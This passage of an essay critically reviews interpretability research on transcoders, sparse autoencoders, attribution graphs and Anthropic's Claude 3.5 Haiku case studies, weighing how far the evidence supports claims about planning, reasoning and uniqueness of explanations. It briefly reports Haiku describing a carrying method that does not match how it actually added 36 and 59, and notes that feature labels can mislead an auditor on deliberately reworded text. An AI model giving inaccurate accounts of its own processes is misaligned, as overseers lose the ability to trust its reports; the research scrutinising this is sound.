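The mistake shows up when the input changes. In its simplest form, the extra feature adds p × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to the output, which is correct for p, since 3 − 2 = 1. If the first number drops to 0.5, the original network returns 0.5, 1, 1, but the extra feature alone gives ReLU(2.5 − 2) = 0.5 in all three places. An explanation based on this feature would imply that the second and third outputs depend on the first input, which they don't.

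Olah called the note very preliminary and asked readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting. The experiment shows that a transcoder can be unfaithful even when it reconstructs its training data well, but it does not estimate how often this happens in a language model. Olah also tried penalising the transcoder for differences between its Jacobian, which describes how its output responds to small changes in the input, and the original's. This removed the memorised feature but left some of the ordinary ones slightly off. Olah doubted that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, because superposition probably adds responses that nobody needs to explain.

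CLTs can depart from the original model's computation in another way, because their features can write to many layers at once. The penalty in Ameisen and colleagues' method depends on the length of a feature's concatenated output vectors. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a concatenated length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write with strength 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. The penalty therefore favors an early feature that supplies the result of a later step directly. If the original model computes B from A and then C from B, a CLT may instead learn to compute both B and C from A.

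*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, demonstrates this in a small logical network with a known circuit. The cross-layer transcoder's version behaved correctly but did not show the intermediate steps. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes led to sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. At least one of two conflicting accounts must be wrong or incomplete, but the true circuit in a real model is not known, so they cannot be checked against it.

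Ameisen and colleagues had already found a case of their own with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer graph had a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer. This is often a welcome simplification, since models seem to keep amplifying the same information from layer to layer. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the CLT's graph left this out. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, they wrote, the CLT is unfaithful here.

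### A test on a known mechanism

A more informative test would be to run the method on a real language model in a case where researchers already know the mechanism. The interpretability company Goodfire did this with GPT-2 Small, using a task in which the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number greater than 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues had traced this ability to particular MLP neurons, which lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later ones.

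Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, about 79 of them active per token. Its token accuracy was 59%, which Goodfire considered consistent with Anthropic's results. The features that most influenced the answer were clearly relevant. One was active just before the larger years in a list of dates, including a date in Roman numerals.

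These features affected the answer differently from Hanna and colleagues' neurons, which adjust to the starting year. The most influential CLT feature raised the scores of large numbers whatever the starting year was, so it could promote 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and mostly promoted numbers from 10 to 30.

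Many narrow features of this kind could still add up to the same comparison. Goodfire also chose the features from a single prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many. So the study doesn't show that the CLT got the mechanism wrong, and it supports the claim that CLTs find features relevant to a task. It is still unclear whether CLTs break the computation into the same parts as the original model, even in this well-studied example.

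### Testing hypotheses in the original model

The best defence of circuit tracing is that its users don't have to trust the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues present each graph as a source of hypotheses, such as "feature A activates feature B, which makes token X more likely". They then test the hypothesis by changing feature A in the original model. If the prediction holds there, the replacement model's imperfections matter much less.

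In the acronym example, they flipped the sign of each group's activations. Suppressing the "Digital" or "Analytics" group weakened the features for saying "DA", as the graph predicted. Over a sample of 20 prompts, they also removed every feature in turn and compared its effect on later features with the influence estimated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly. This is good evidence that the graphs contain real information about the original model.

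But some of the confirmation is almost automatic. The experimenters hold the attention patterns fixed during the test, as they do in the graph, so the direct effect of A on B comes from multiplying fixed weights and can hardly differ in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they get this part "for free". The test is informative about the later steps, in which B is supposed to affect C and C the output.

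The tests are also lenient in other ways. Researchers usually change a whole group of features at once and check whether the effects go in the expected direction. They try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero often doesn't change the output, so they push it to a negative multiple of its normal value. In the acronym example, suppressing the feature for saying "A" had a minor effect at −1 times its normal value and a noticeable one at −5. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, which would explain why they have to overcompensate. That may be right, but a result at −5 still has the usual weakness of steering far outside the normal range.

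A more general test found a weaker match. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, and the size of the replacement model's effects could be badly wrong, more so with larger CLTs. The researchers suspected that the frozen normalisation was partly responsible, and concluded that the circuit descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level".

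A successful intervention can therefore show that a group of features affects the original model's output, and that some of the knock-on effects in the graph also occur in the original. That reaches the second step on the scale of evidence, and in favourable cases part of the third. It can't show that the original has no other route to the same answer, because the test doesn't cover the error nodes or the unexplained attention. It also doesn't show that the mechanism is the same on another prompt. Those claims need further experiments, with the attention patterns free to change, with features at normal strength, and on prompts that the researchers didn't use to draw the graph.

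### Tracing circuits in the original neurons

Researchers can also avoid relying on an unreliable replacement model by tracing circuits in the original model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They had noticed that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs mostly used the MLP's final output instead of the neurons themselves. Switching to the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

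Their main test was grammatical agreement, such as choosing "like" or "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". To score a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average value and measured how well the model still preferred the correct verb:

score = (preference with the circuit − preference with no neurons) ÷ (preference with the full model − preference with no neurons)

"No neurons" means every neuron is set to its average value. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score. The experiment runs in the original model, so there is no reconstruction error and no trained substitute that could have learned a different mechanism.

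The method still freezes attention and normalisation when it estimates influence, although the final tests don't depend on the estimates being right. The connections are also harder to simplify than the list of neurons. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed around 100,000 connections to score above 0.8. People also still have to interpret the neurons. When Arora and colleagues traced a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found 257 influential neurons and hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. Strikingly, these fell into the same six groups as in Anthropic's study of a different model, but steering the group for "state" did not change the model's top answer. One neuron in the group for saying "Austin" had a description about words ending in "un".

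Ameisen and colleagues had also compared CLTs with neurons, and CLTs did better on every measure. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison kept the most active neurons and didn't apply the tracing method to the neurons directly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, suggests that the two approaches overlap more than either side assumed. In 13 public transcoders, many features were near copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies made up about half or more of all feature activations.

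The remaining features looked less like parts of the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 appeared in both. That is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer if each is counted twice, once for positive and once for negative activations. They also compared the Jacobians of the features with those of the original MLP, as Olah had suggested. With 1 as perfect agreement, all the features together scored about 0.3, as did the neuron copies alone, while the other features alone scored about 0.05.

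These results come mostly from per-layer transcoders on open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The evidence on cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) is preliminary and comes from two small CLTs, where the features that wrote most to later layers tended to resemble neurons least. It is too early to conclude that most features in Haiku's CLT are artefacts.

Transcoder features still have one clear advantage over neurons. They are easier to label across the full range of activations. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. The example that most strongly activated the transcoder feature contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the neuron's top example almost never did.

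## "Tracing the thoughts": the cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In its announcement of the March 2025 circuit papers, Anthropic said that Claude plans its rhymes, combines facts to reach answers, and incorrectly describes how it does arithmetic. Each claim is based on a case study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues, who built an attribution graph from the replacement model and then tested parts of it by intervening in Haiku itself.

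### How Anthropic chose the cases

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those they believe they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call the cases "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They suspect similar mechanisms operate on other prompts but don't guarantee it. Anthropic's announcement describes them as "simple tasks representative of ten crucial model behaviors". A reader could easily take "representative" to mean typical, though Anthropic may only mean that each task is an example of a behaviour.

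Showing that a mechanism exists doesn't require a random sample. If the mechanism operates on one prompt, the model has it, however many other prompts the researchers gave up on. The researchers also tried to choose each case before running interventions on it, and they fixed their labels and feature groups before measuring the effects. This makes it less likely that they picked cases because the tests came out well.

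Selected cases are much worse evidence about how often something happens. Suppose researchers trace 100 prompts, get readable graphs for 25, and find two-step reasoning in 20 of those. The other 75 prompts might all involve two-step reasoning, or none might, so the true share could be anything from 20% to 95%. Reporting 80%, from 20 of the 25, would assume that the readable prompts are like the unreadable ones. They probably aren't, because a computation with a few large, easily named steps is easier to trace than one spread over hundreds of small effects. The published cases therefore probably make Haiku's computations look simpler than they generally are.

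### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It could get there by working out the state first or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph showed both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". There were also direct connections from the Dallas features to "Austin".

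Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku, which weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same question about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swapping in features for places other than US states could also change the answer, but some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention.

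These results are persuasive, but they come from a handful of swaps on one prompt. The researchers didn't measure how much Haiku's normal answer depends on Texas and how much on the direct route.

According to Anthropic, Claude answers the question by putting separate facts together "rather than regurgitating a memorized response." The "rather than" is too strong, because the paper concludes that two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut. The evidence supports saying that, on this prompt, Haiku represents Texas as an intermediate step and uses it to choose "Austin", while a more direct route from Dallas also contributes.

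Later work suggests that the intermediate step is common for questions like this. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), an automated method found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 such questions. Doubling those features made the correct answer more likely and setting them to zero made it less likely, so the effect didn't depend on large negative values. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tried every swap of states in Gemma 2 and got the intended capital for 72.8% of pairs, although different swaps required steering different groups of features.

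*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) looked at where Gemma 3 4B uses the intermediate step. Replacing the state or country at the city's token redirected the answer 92% to 98% of the time. The state was also readable at the last token of the prompt, but the model didn't use it there. Anyone who read "Texas" and then "Austin" at that last token would have guessed the right steps but the wrong location.

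### Adding 36 and 59

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed several parallel paths that together gave 95. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for adding a number near 57 leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another worked out the last digit, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the final digit of 36 in the sum 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98. One would expect this if Haiku's estimate of the sum was unaffected and the last digit now came from 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for the final digit of 59, Haiku answered 91, although the same reasoning would lead one to expect 92. The researchers warned against reading too much into such numbers.

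A test on a journal citation gives clearer evidence. Haiku has to complete the year for volume 36 of a journal. The year is 1959 plus 36, and the same feature for 6 plus 9 helps Haiku write "1995". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that feature with one for 9 plus 9, Haiku wrote "1998".

They also asked Haiku how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Haiku might have used a different method in a conversation than on a bare sum, so they traced the "95" in the conversation too, and found the same features.

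The researchers didn't trace how the model produced its explanation. The experiment therefore doesn't show what produced the sentence about carrying, or whether that sentence would have changed if they had altered the model's method of adding. The graph also leaves out part of the computation, so the absence of a carrying step is weaker evidence than the presence of the parallel paths. The explanation is also partly right, since the school method relies on a memorised fact about 6 + 9, as the model's does. The two methods differ mainly in how they get the tens digit right.

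In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that Claude seems to be "unaware of the sophisticated 'mental math' strategies" it learned in training. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, which doesn't match the parallel paths they had found. "Seems" is a useful hedge, but one exchange can't settle whether Claude is aware of its strategies, and the researchers give no figure for how often this mismatch happens. Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain sums from people's explanations but has to develop its own way of doing them. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

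### Choosing the rhyme before the line

In the rhyme case, Haiku follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features promoted the final word and also, through features for comparisons, the earlier word "like". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

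When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed both rhyme words and injected a feature for "green" at each token in turn. This changed the final word only at the newline.

In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. One line printed as a success ends in "hare", so the injection seems to carry the idea of a rabbit as well as the word. The 70% measures how well steering works, not how often Haiku plans. The closest evidence they give on how often it plans is that they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, either the cross-layer transcoder had no feature for the planned word or there was no plan. They also don't report the steering strength, as Jacopin (2026) points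 out in *Planning or Improvisation?*, so readers can't judge how far it went beyond normal activity.

Anthropic wrote that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead," where "many words" means one line of verse. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that in about half of the poems examined, Haiku had features for a possible rhyme word active before it started the line, and that in the poem studied most closely, those features affected both the last word and the words leading up to it.

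### Rhymes in other models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Haiku because it is a closed model. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at the end of the first line, away from one rhyme and towards another. In one example, Gemma 2 9B wrote "bathed in a golden light" instead of a line ending in "sing".

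To check whether the earlier words had changed to suit the new rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in the final word again. The model produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the words before a rhyme help prepare for it. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models.

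But most of these models responded well to steering only when it was applied at the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. Changing the activations at that word is a lot like changing the prompt. The model may not select a rhyme at that point, since it can still attend to the word while generating the second line. Steering at the newline, where Haiku's plan seemed to be, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

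Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar division. In the largest models of three families, a linear probe could predict the coming rhyme from the newline's activations. When Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a line that ended in a different rhyme word, Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, while Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never did. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast is large, and it shows that size alone doesn't determine whether a model plans this way.

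The evidence from smaller models is mostly negative:

- Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, steered the rhyme features of Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the larger ones this often changed the rhyme, but the new lines were no better at leading up to the new rhyme than the old lines were. Planning did appear over shorter distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" helped the 14-billion-parameter model choose "an" over "a".
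- Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the model seems to have improvised. On programming tasks the same model sometimes planned.
- Jacopin injected rhyme words at the newline in small open models. In one set of tests, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end didn't follow it. Replacing the newline's whole activation at every layer, which requires no features at all, moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

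Jacopin regards these results as a limit on how far the Haiku finding extends and doesn't claim to refute it. That seems right, since Haiku is much larger than the models in those tests and Jacopin had to find features by a different method. But small models can often rhyme without any sign of a plan at the newline, so a good couplet alone is not evidence of planning.

### Whether "plan", "reason" and "thought" can be defined by function

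One defence of Anthropic's wording is that "plan" can describe what a mechanism does. People say that a chess program plans without implying that it has a mind. Hanna and Ameisen offer such a definition, under which a model plans if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write both that word and earlier words that prepare for it. Predicting the future word from the activations isn't enough to show planning, because a probe could also predict the future output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and such a model doesn't need a plan.

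Haiku meets this definition in the carrot poem. Lindsey and colleagues add that the model had more than one candidate rhyme, and that pushing it towards one or the other changed the line. "Reason" can be defined similarly, for example as computing an intermediate result and using it to reach an answer. Haiku meets that definition in the Dallas case.

The objection is that words like "plan" ordinarily mean more than this. A person with a plan can usually compare it with alternatives and revise it. Two rhyme features active at once show that the model represents two candidates, but not that it weighs them against each other. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued more generally that a system that takes the same time to produce every token can't be reasoning in a principled way on its own. Maar and colleagues accept that this also applies to planning inside a model, but reply that a model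 can still plan in a simpler, heuristic way, much as people plan ahead when they speak. This reply is convincing for rhymes, but it relies on a weaker sense of "plan".

A functional definition of planning is useful only if the reader knows which one the researcher is using, because "Claude plans ahead" could be true under one definition and false under another. Maar and colleagues count Qwen3 models among those that plan their rhymes, while Hanna and Ameisen find that models from the same family lack half of what planning requires. Nainani and colleagues add the condition that suppressing the plan must change the very next token.

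The word "thought" is harder to defend. If it means any intermediate representation that affects the output, Haiku's "Texas" is a thought, but so is the carried digit in a pocket calculator. These experiments provide no evidence of thought in a sense closer to what people have when they think. Anthropic puts "thinking" in quotation marks at one point in the announcement, but elsewhere writes without them that Claude "thinks of possible rhyming words in advance". "Tracing the thoughts" also suggests that the researchers can follow whatever the model is doing, when they traced only some of the steps.

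## Whether an explanation is the only one that fits

When researchers announce "the mechanism" behind an answer or "the features" of a model, the word "the" implies that no other account fits the evidence equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. In interpretability, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, likewise call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards researchers have set for validity. They argue that the field has mostly taken identifiability for granted.

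### Two accounts of one sum

Suppose a small network adds three numbers. Three units in its hidden layer hold a, b and c, and the output unit adds all three in one step. Two researchers propose different algorithms for it:

- Account A: add a and b, then add c.
- Account B: add b and c, then add a.

To test account A, they run the network on 2, 3, 4 and again on 5, 1, 8. They then repeat the first run, but with the values of the first two units from the second run. Account A predicts an intermediate sum of 5 + 1 = 6 and an output of 6 + 4 = 10, and the network outputs 10. To test account B, they instead use the values of the last two units from the second run. Account B predicts an intermediate sum of 1 + 8 = 9 and an output of 2 + 9 = 11, and the network outputs 11.

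Both accounts pass this test for any numbers, although the network never computes either intermediate sum as a separate step. These swaps, called interchange interventions, are a standard way to test whether a network implements an algorithm. More swaps wouldn't rule out either account, because the grouping never affects the total.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly after they deleted the rest of the network. They then assigned each neuron in a circuit a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. The average circuit had about 536 possible assignments, and there were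 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, and they fit the network in a total of 159 ways.

The raw counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, since some of the 85 circuits may differ by only a connection or two. The conflict between the two algorithms is more serious. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

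Fewer explanations might fit a language model, because it uses the same neurons for many tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical operations at once, the number of valid explanations fell, at least up to four operations. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. They acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size needs to show why. It seems fair to me to ask that of anyone who writes "the mechanism".

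### Maps that fit any algorithm

In the adding network, each number has its own unit. In a language model, a variable is usually spread over many neurons, so researchers train a map that converts the activations to new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between two runs, and convert back. The map is usually linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any reversible function. They proved that some such map will then match any algorithm to any network perfectly, provided that:

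- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- every layer gives different inputs different activations, so it loses no information about the input;
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network and the algorithm give the same answers on the task.

Each activation identifies the input that produced it, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's intermediate value itself, then select an activation that makes the network give the required output. This works whatever method the network uses. Nonlinear probes for Othello-GPT raised a similar worry, since they might have computed the board state themselves.

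Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on real models. The models were given sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. The nonlinear map perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

Causal tests can still be informative. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. A good score from a linear map on new names is therefore much better evidence than a perfect score alone. But a model may store some information nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be in that case. Requiring a linear map also doesn't settle every case. Both accounts of the adding network meet that requirement,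 because a + b and b + c are each a direction in the space of its three units.

### Different features from the same data

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random numbers they started from, then paired up features across the SAEs. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7, where 1 means the two point in the same direction.

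Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two with 32,000 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the others. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. For example, one was active on "the" and similar words in legal text, and its label predicted its activity well.

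The overlap depends on the training method and the size of the SAEs. SAEs that penalise the total strength of their features overlapped more than those that keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs for GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap. Anthropic's early SAEs used the penalty, so their overlap may be higher than 30%. But they were far larger, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as SAEs grew.

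The training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't always favour one answer. One feature at strength 1 and two copies of it at strength ½ give the same reconstruction and the same total strength. If two concepts always occur together, reconstruction alone can't separate them, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Requiring fewer active features usually makes an SAE easier to read, but it also increases the reconstruction error, and even an SAE with no error could be one of several that fit.

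Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, argue that the instability is built in because the objective depends only on the activations at one layer, not on how the model produces or uses them. They propose instead to treat the layers as time steps and fit a linear rule for how a chosen set of functions of the activation changes from one step to the next. The eigenvalues of this rule, which describe how fast its basic patterns grow or shrink, do not depend on the researcher's choice of coordinates. Under their assumptions, the error in estimating the eigenvalues falls in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of samples, so 100 times as much data gives a tenth of the error.

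In their tests, the estimates converged for all three language models, but at the predicted rate for only one. The patterns were also worse than principal components, a standard statistical method, at predicting the effects of removing parts of a model. Dhor and Chen conclude that the patterns they can identify are not ones people can read. Their result provides a fingerprint of a model but no unique list of concepts.

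### Whether features are basic units

Even if every training run gave the same features, those features might not be the model's basic units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They tested for completeness and indivisibility.

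"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are complete and indivisible. To test completeness, it added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information. Others improved it, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. To test indivisibility, the paper trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE broke a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to combine concepts in a single feature, as it did when the feature for "short" absorbed "starts with S".

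Leask and colleagues' evidence against completeness is stronger for the SAEs they tested than for SAEs in general, since a much larger one might miss less. Their Einstein result could also occur if a model had a real unit for Einstein whose direction happened to lie near those for related concepts. Still, they give good reason to doubt that training larger SAEs will eventually produce a fixed list of basic units, and they suggest choosing the size that suits the task.

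### What null tests rule out

In 2009, neuroscientists reported that they had put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, shown it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity. They had tested thousands of points in the scan, and some looked significant by chance when they did not correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from this experiment and recommends a similar check on interpretability methods.

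The check is a null test, in which researchers apply the same method to versions of the network from which they have removed whatever they claim to have found, and count how often it scores as well as on the real network. Suppose a method scores 0.8 on the real network, and 3 of 99 randomised copies reach at least 0.8. The p-value is (3 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.04, so a score this high would be fairly unusual if the explanation were only an artefact. The right comparison depends on the claim. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters at all, while shuffling the labels tests whether a probe could have learned arbitrary labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising only part of a network or using a partly trained one.

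In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. They then automatically labelled and scored a sample of features from each SAE.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared scored close to chance, so the test could detect a lack of structure. In small models, the trained version did better, which is consistent with Anthropic's earlier result on a one-layer transformer.

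Random networks can score well because text has its own structure. Even with random weights, a network gives the token "bridge" a consistent activation, and an SAE can learn an easily labeled feature for that token. Heap and colleagues therefore show that a high average label score isn't evidence that an SAE has found what the model learned. But the SAEs did find something more in the trained models, whose features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while those in random networks stayed tied to one token or a few.

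Null tests of circuits have given more encouraging results. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) sets three strict conditions. A circuit should do the task as well as the full model, removing it should remove the ability, and it should have no unnecessary connections. Two circuits that had been deliberately built into networks behaved as expected. Of four circuits discovered in trained transformers, one met two conditions, one met one, and two met none. The researchers removed about half the connections from GPT-2's circuit for continuing a range of years, and it still reproduced the model's behavior just as accurately.

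Shi and colleagues conclude that the discovered circuits fall short of the ideal but are far better than random parts of the network. The two from GPT-2 reproduced the model's behavior more closely than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

None of this shows that an explanation is the only one that fits. A random network can't add, so both accounts of the adding network would easily pass a null test.

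### Interpretations that change with a synonym

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, a formal paper from September 2026, raises a different problem. Ladner and Althoff (2026) ask whether an interpretation stays the same when someone rewords the input. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers usually read an interpretation from a stand-in, such as an SAE or a transcoder, and not from the model itself.
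2. The interpretation is only as trustworthy as the match between the stand-in and the model.
3. If the model is robust, rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should leave the most active features in place.
4. With existing stand-ins, small rewordings change many of those features, and the stand-in can differ substantially from the model.
5. Existing stand-ins therefore don't support reliable interpretations when someone may be choosing words to mislead an auditor.

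For the fourth step, they compared the 20 most active features before and after changing the wording of a sentence. When they replaced one word with a synonym, an SAE for GPT-2 kept about 11 of the 20 in an average layer, and one for Gemma 2 2B kept 17 or 18. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the SAEs kept about 5 and 14, respectively.

The formal part replaces individual tests with a bound on the stand-in's error. For one layer at a time, Ladner and Althoff enclose the activations from many rewordings in a single region, then prove that the error stays below some number throughout that region. In GPT-2, the error grew in later layers. Retraining an SAE to account for this bound reduced the bound by about 90%.

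The third step is the weakest. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction in 21% of the cases where one word was replaced with a synonym, and a faithful stand-in should change its prediction when the model does. After the retraining, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features were certain to survive a rewording, which Ladner and Althoff attribute to the model's fragility. The region may also include activations that no real sentence produces, so the bound could be too pessimistic.

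The results are good reason not to trust a feature label on text written to deceive. "Misery" is too strong a word for bounds on single layers, mostly in GPT-2. The argument also doesn't settle whether an explanation is unique, since a stand-in that matched the model perfectly could still be one of several that do.

### When several explanations are acceptable

Sometimes two explanations are both true because they describe different levels. A physiologist can explain a heartbeat by the movement of the heart's chambers, and a biochemist by ions crossing cell membranes. Similarly, one SAE's "San Francisco" feature and another's eleven narrower ones can both be accurate. But competing explanations don't always describe different levels. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. Accounts A and B also differ on which sum the network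 computes first, and neither is a more detailed version of the other.

A more practical reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. An engineer who wants to stop a model from repeating a name needs only one intervention that works, even if three others would work as well. I think this is right, but the researcher then has to show that the intervention works on the prompts where it will be used, because two circuits can produce the same output on every test prompt and different outputs on the next one.

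Evidence often narrows the possibilities to a group of explanations that the experiments can't tell apart. Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers can then safely claim whatever those explanations have in common. Accounts A and B agree that the output depends on all three numbers and equals their sum. A paper on that network could say so and add that the network's behaviour is "consistent with" adding a and b first, but it couldn't say that the network does add them first.

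Researchers can soundly describe their results as "a circuit that reproduces this behaviour on these prompts" or "features found by this SAE" if their tests support those descriptions. Calling the features "the features of Llama 3" is not sound if training the SAE from another random starting point would have produced a mostly different list. To call an explanation "the mechanism", researchers need to name the plausible rival explanations and run an experiment for which the explanations predict different results.

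## "Introspection", "emotion" and "global workspace": terms borrowed from the study of minds

Rival explanations are easier to overlook when a measurement is named after one of them. Suppose a researcher adds a direction for "lightning" to a model's activations, asks the model what is on its mind, and counts how often it answers "lightning". The researcher could call the result a naming rate or a measure of introspection, but "introspection" implies that the model found the answer by examining its own state.

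Between October 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic researchers borrowed the terms "introspection", "emotion" and "global workspace" from the study of minds. They defined each term by what a mechanism does, then tested some of what the term ordinarily implies.

### Introspection and emotion concepts

In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published a paper on "emergent introspective awareness" in language models. Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on that state, and wasn't inferred from the model's earlier output. To test for this, Lindsey injected the direction for a concept into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 said it did and named the concept in about a fifth of trials. That is far better than guessing, but in most trials the model didn't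 show the awareness described in the title.

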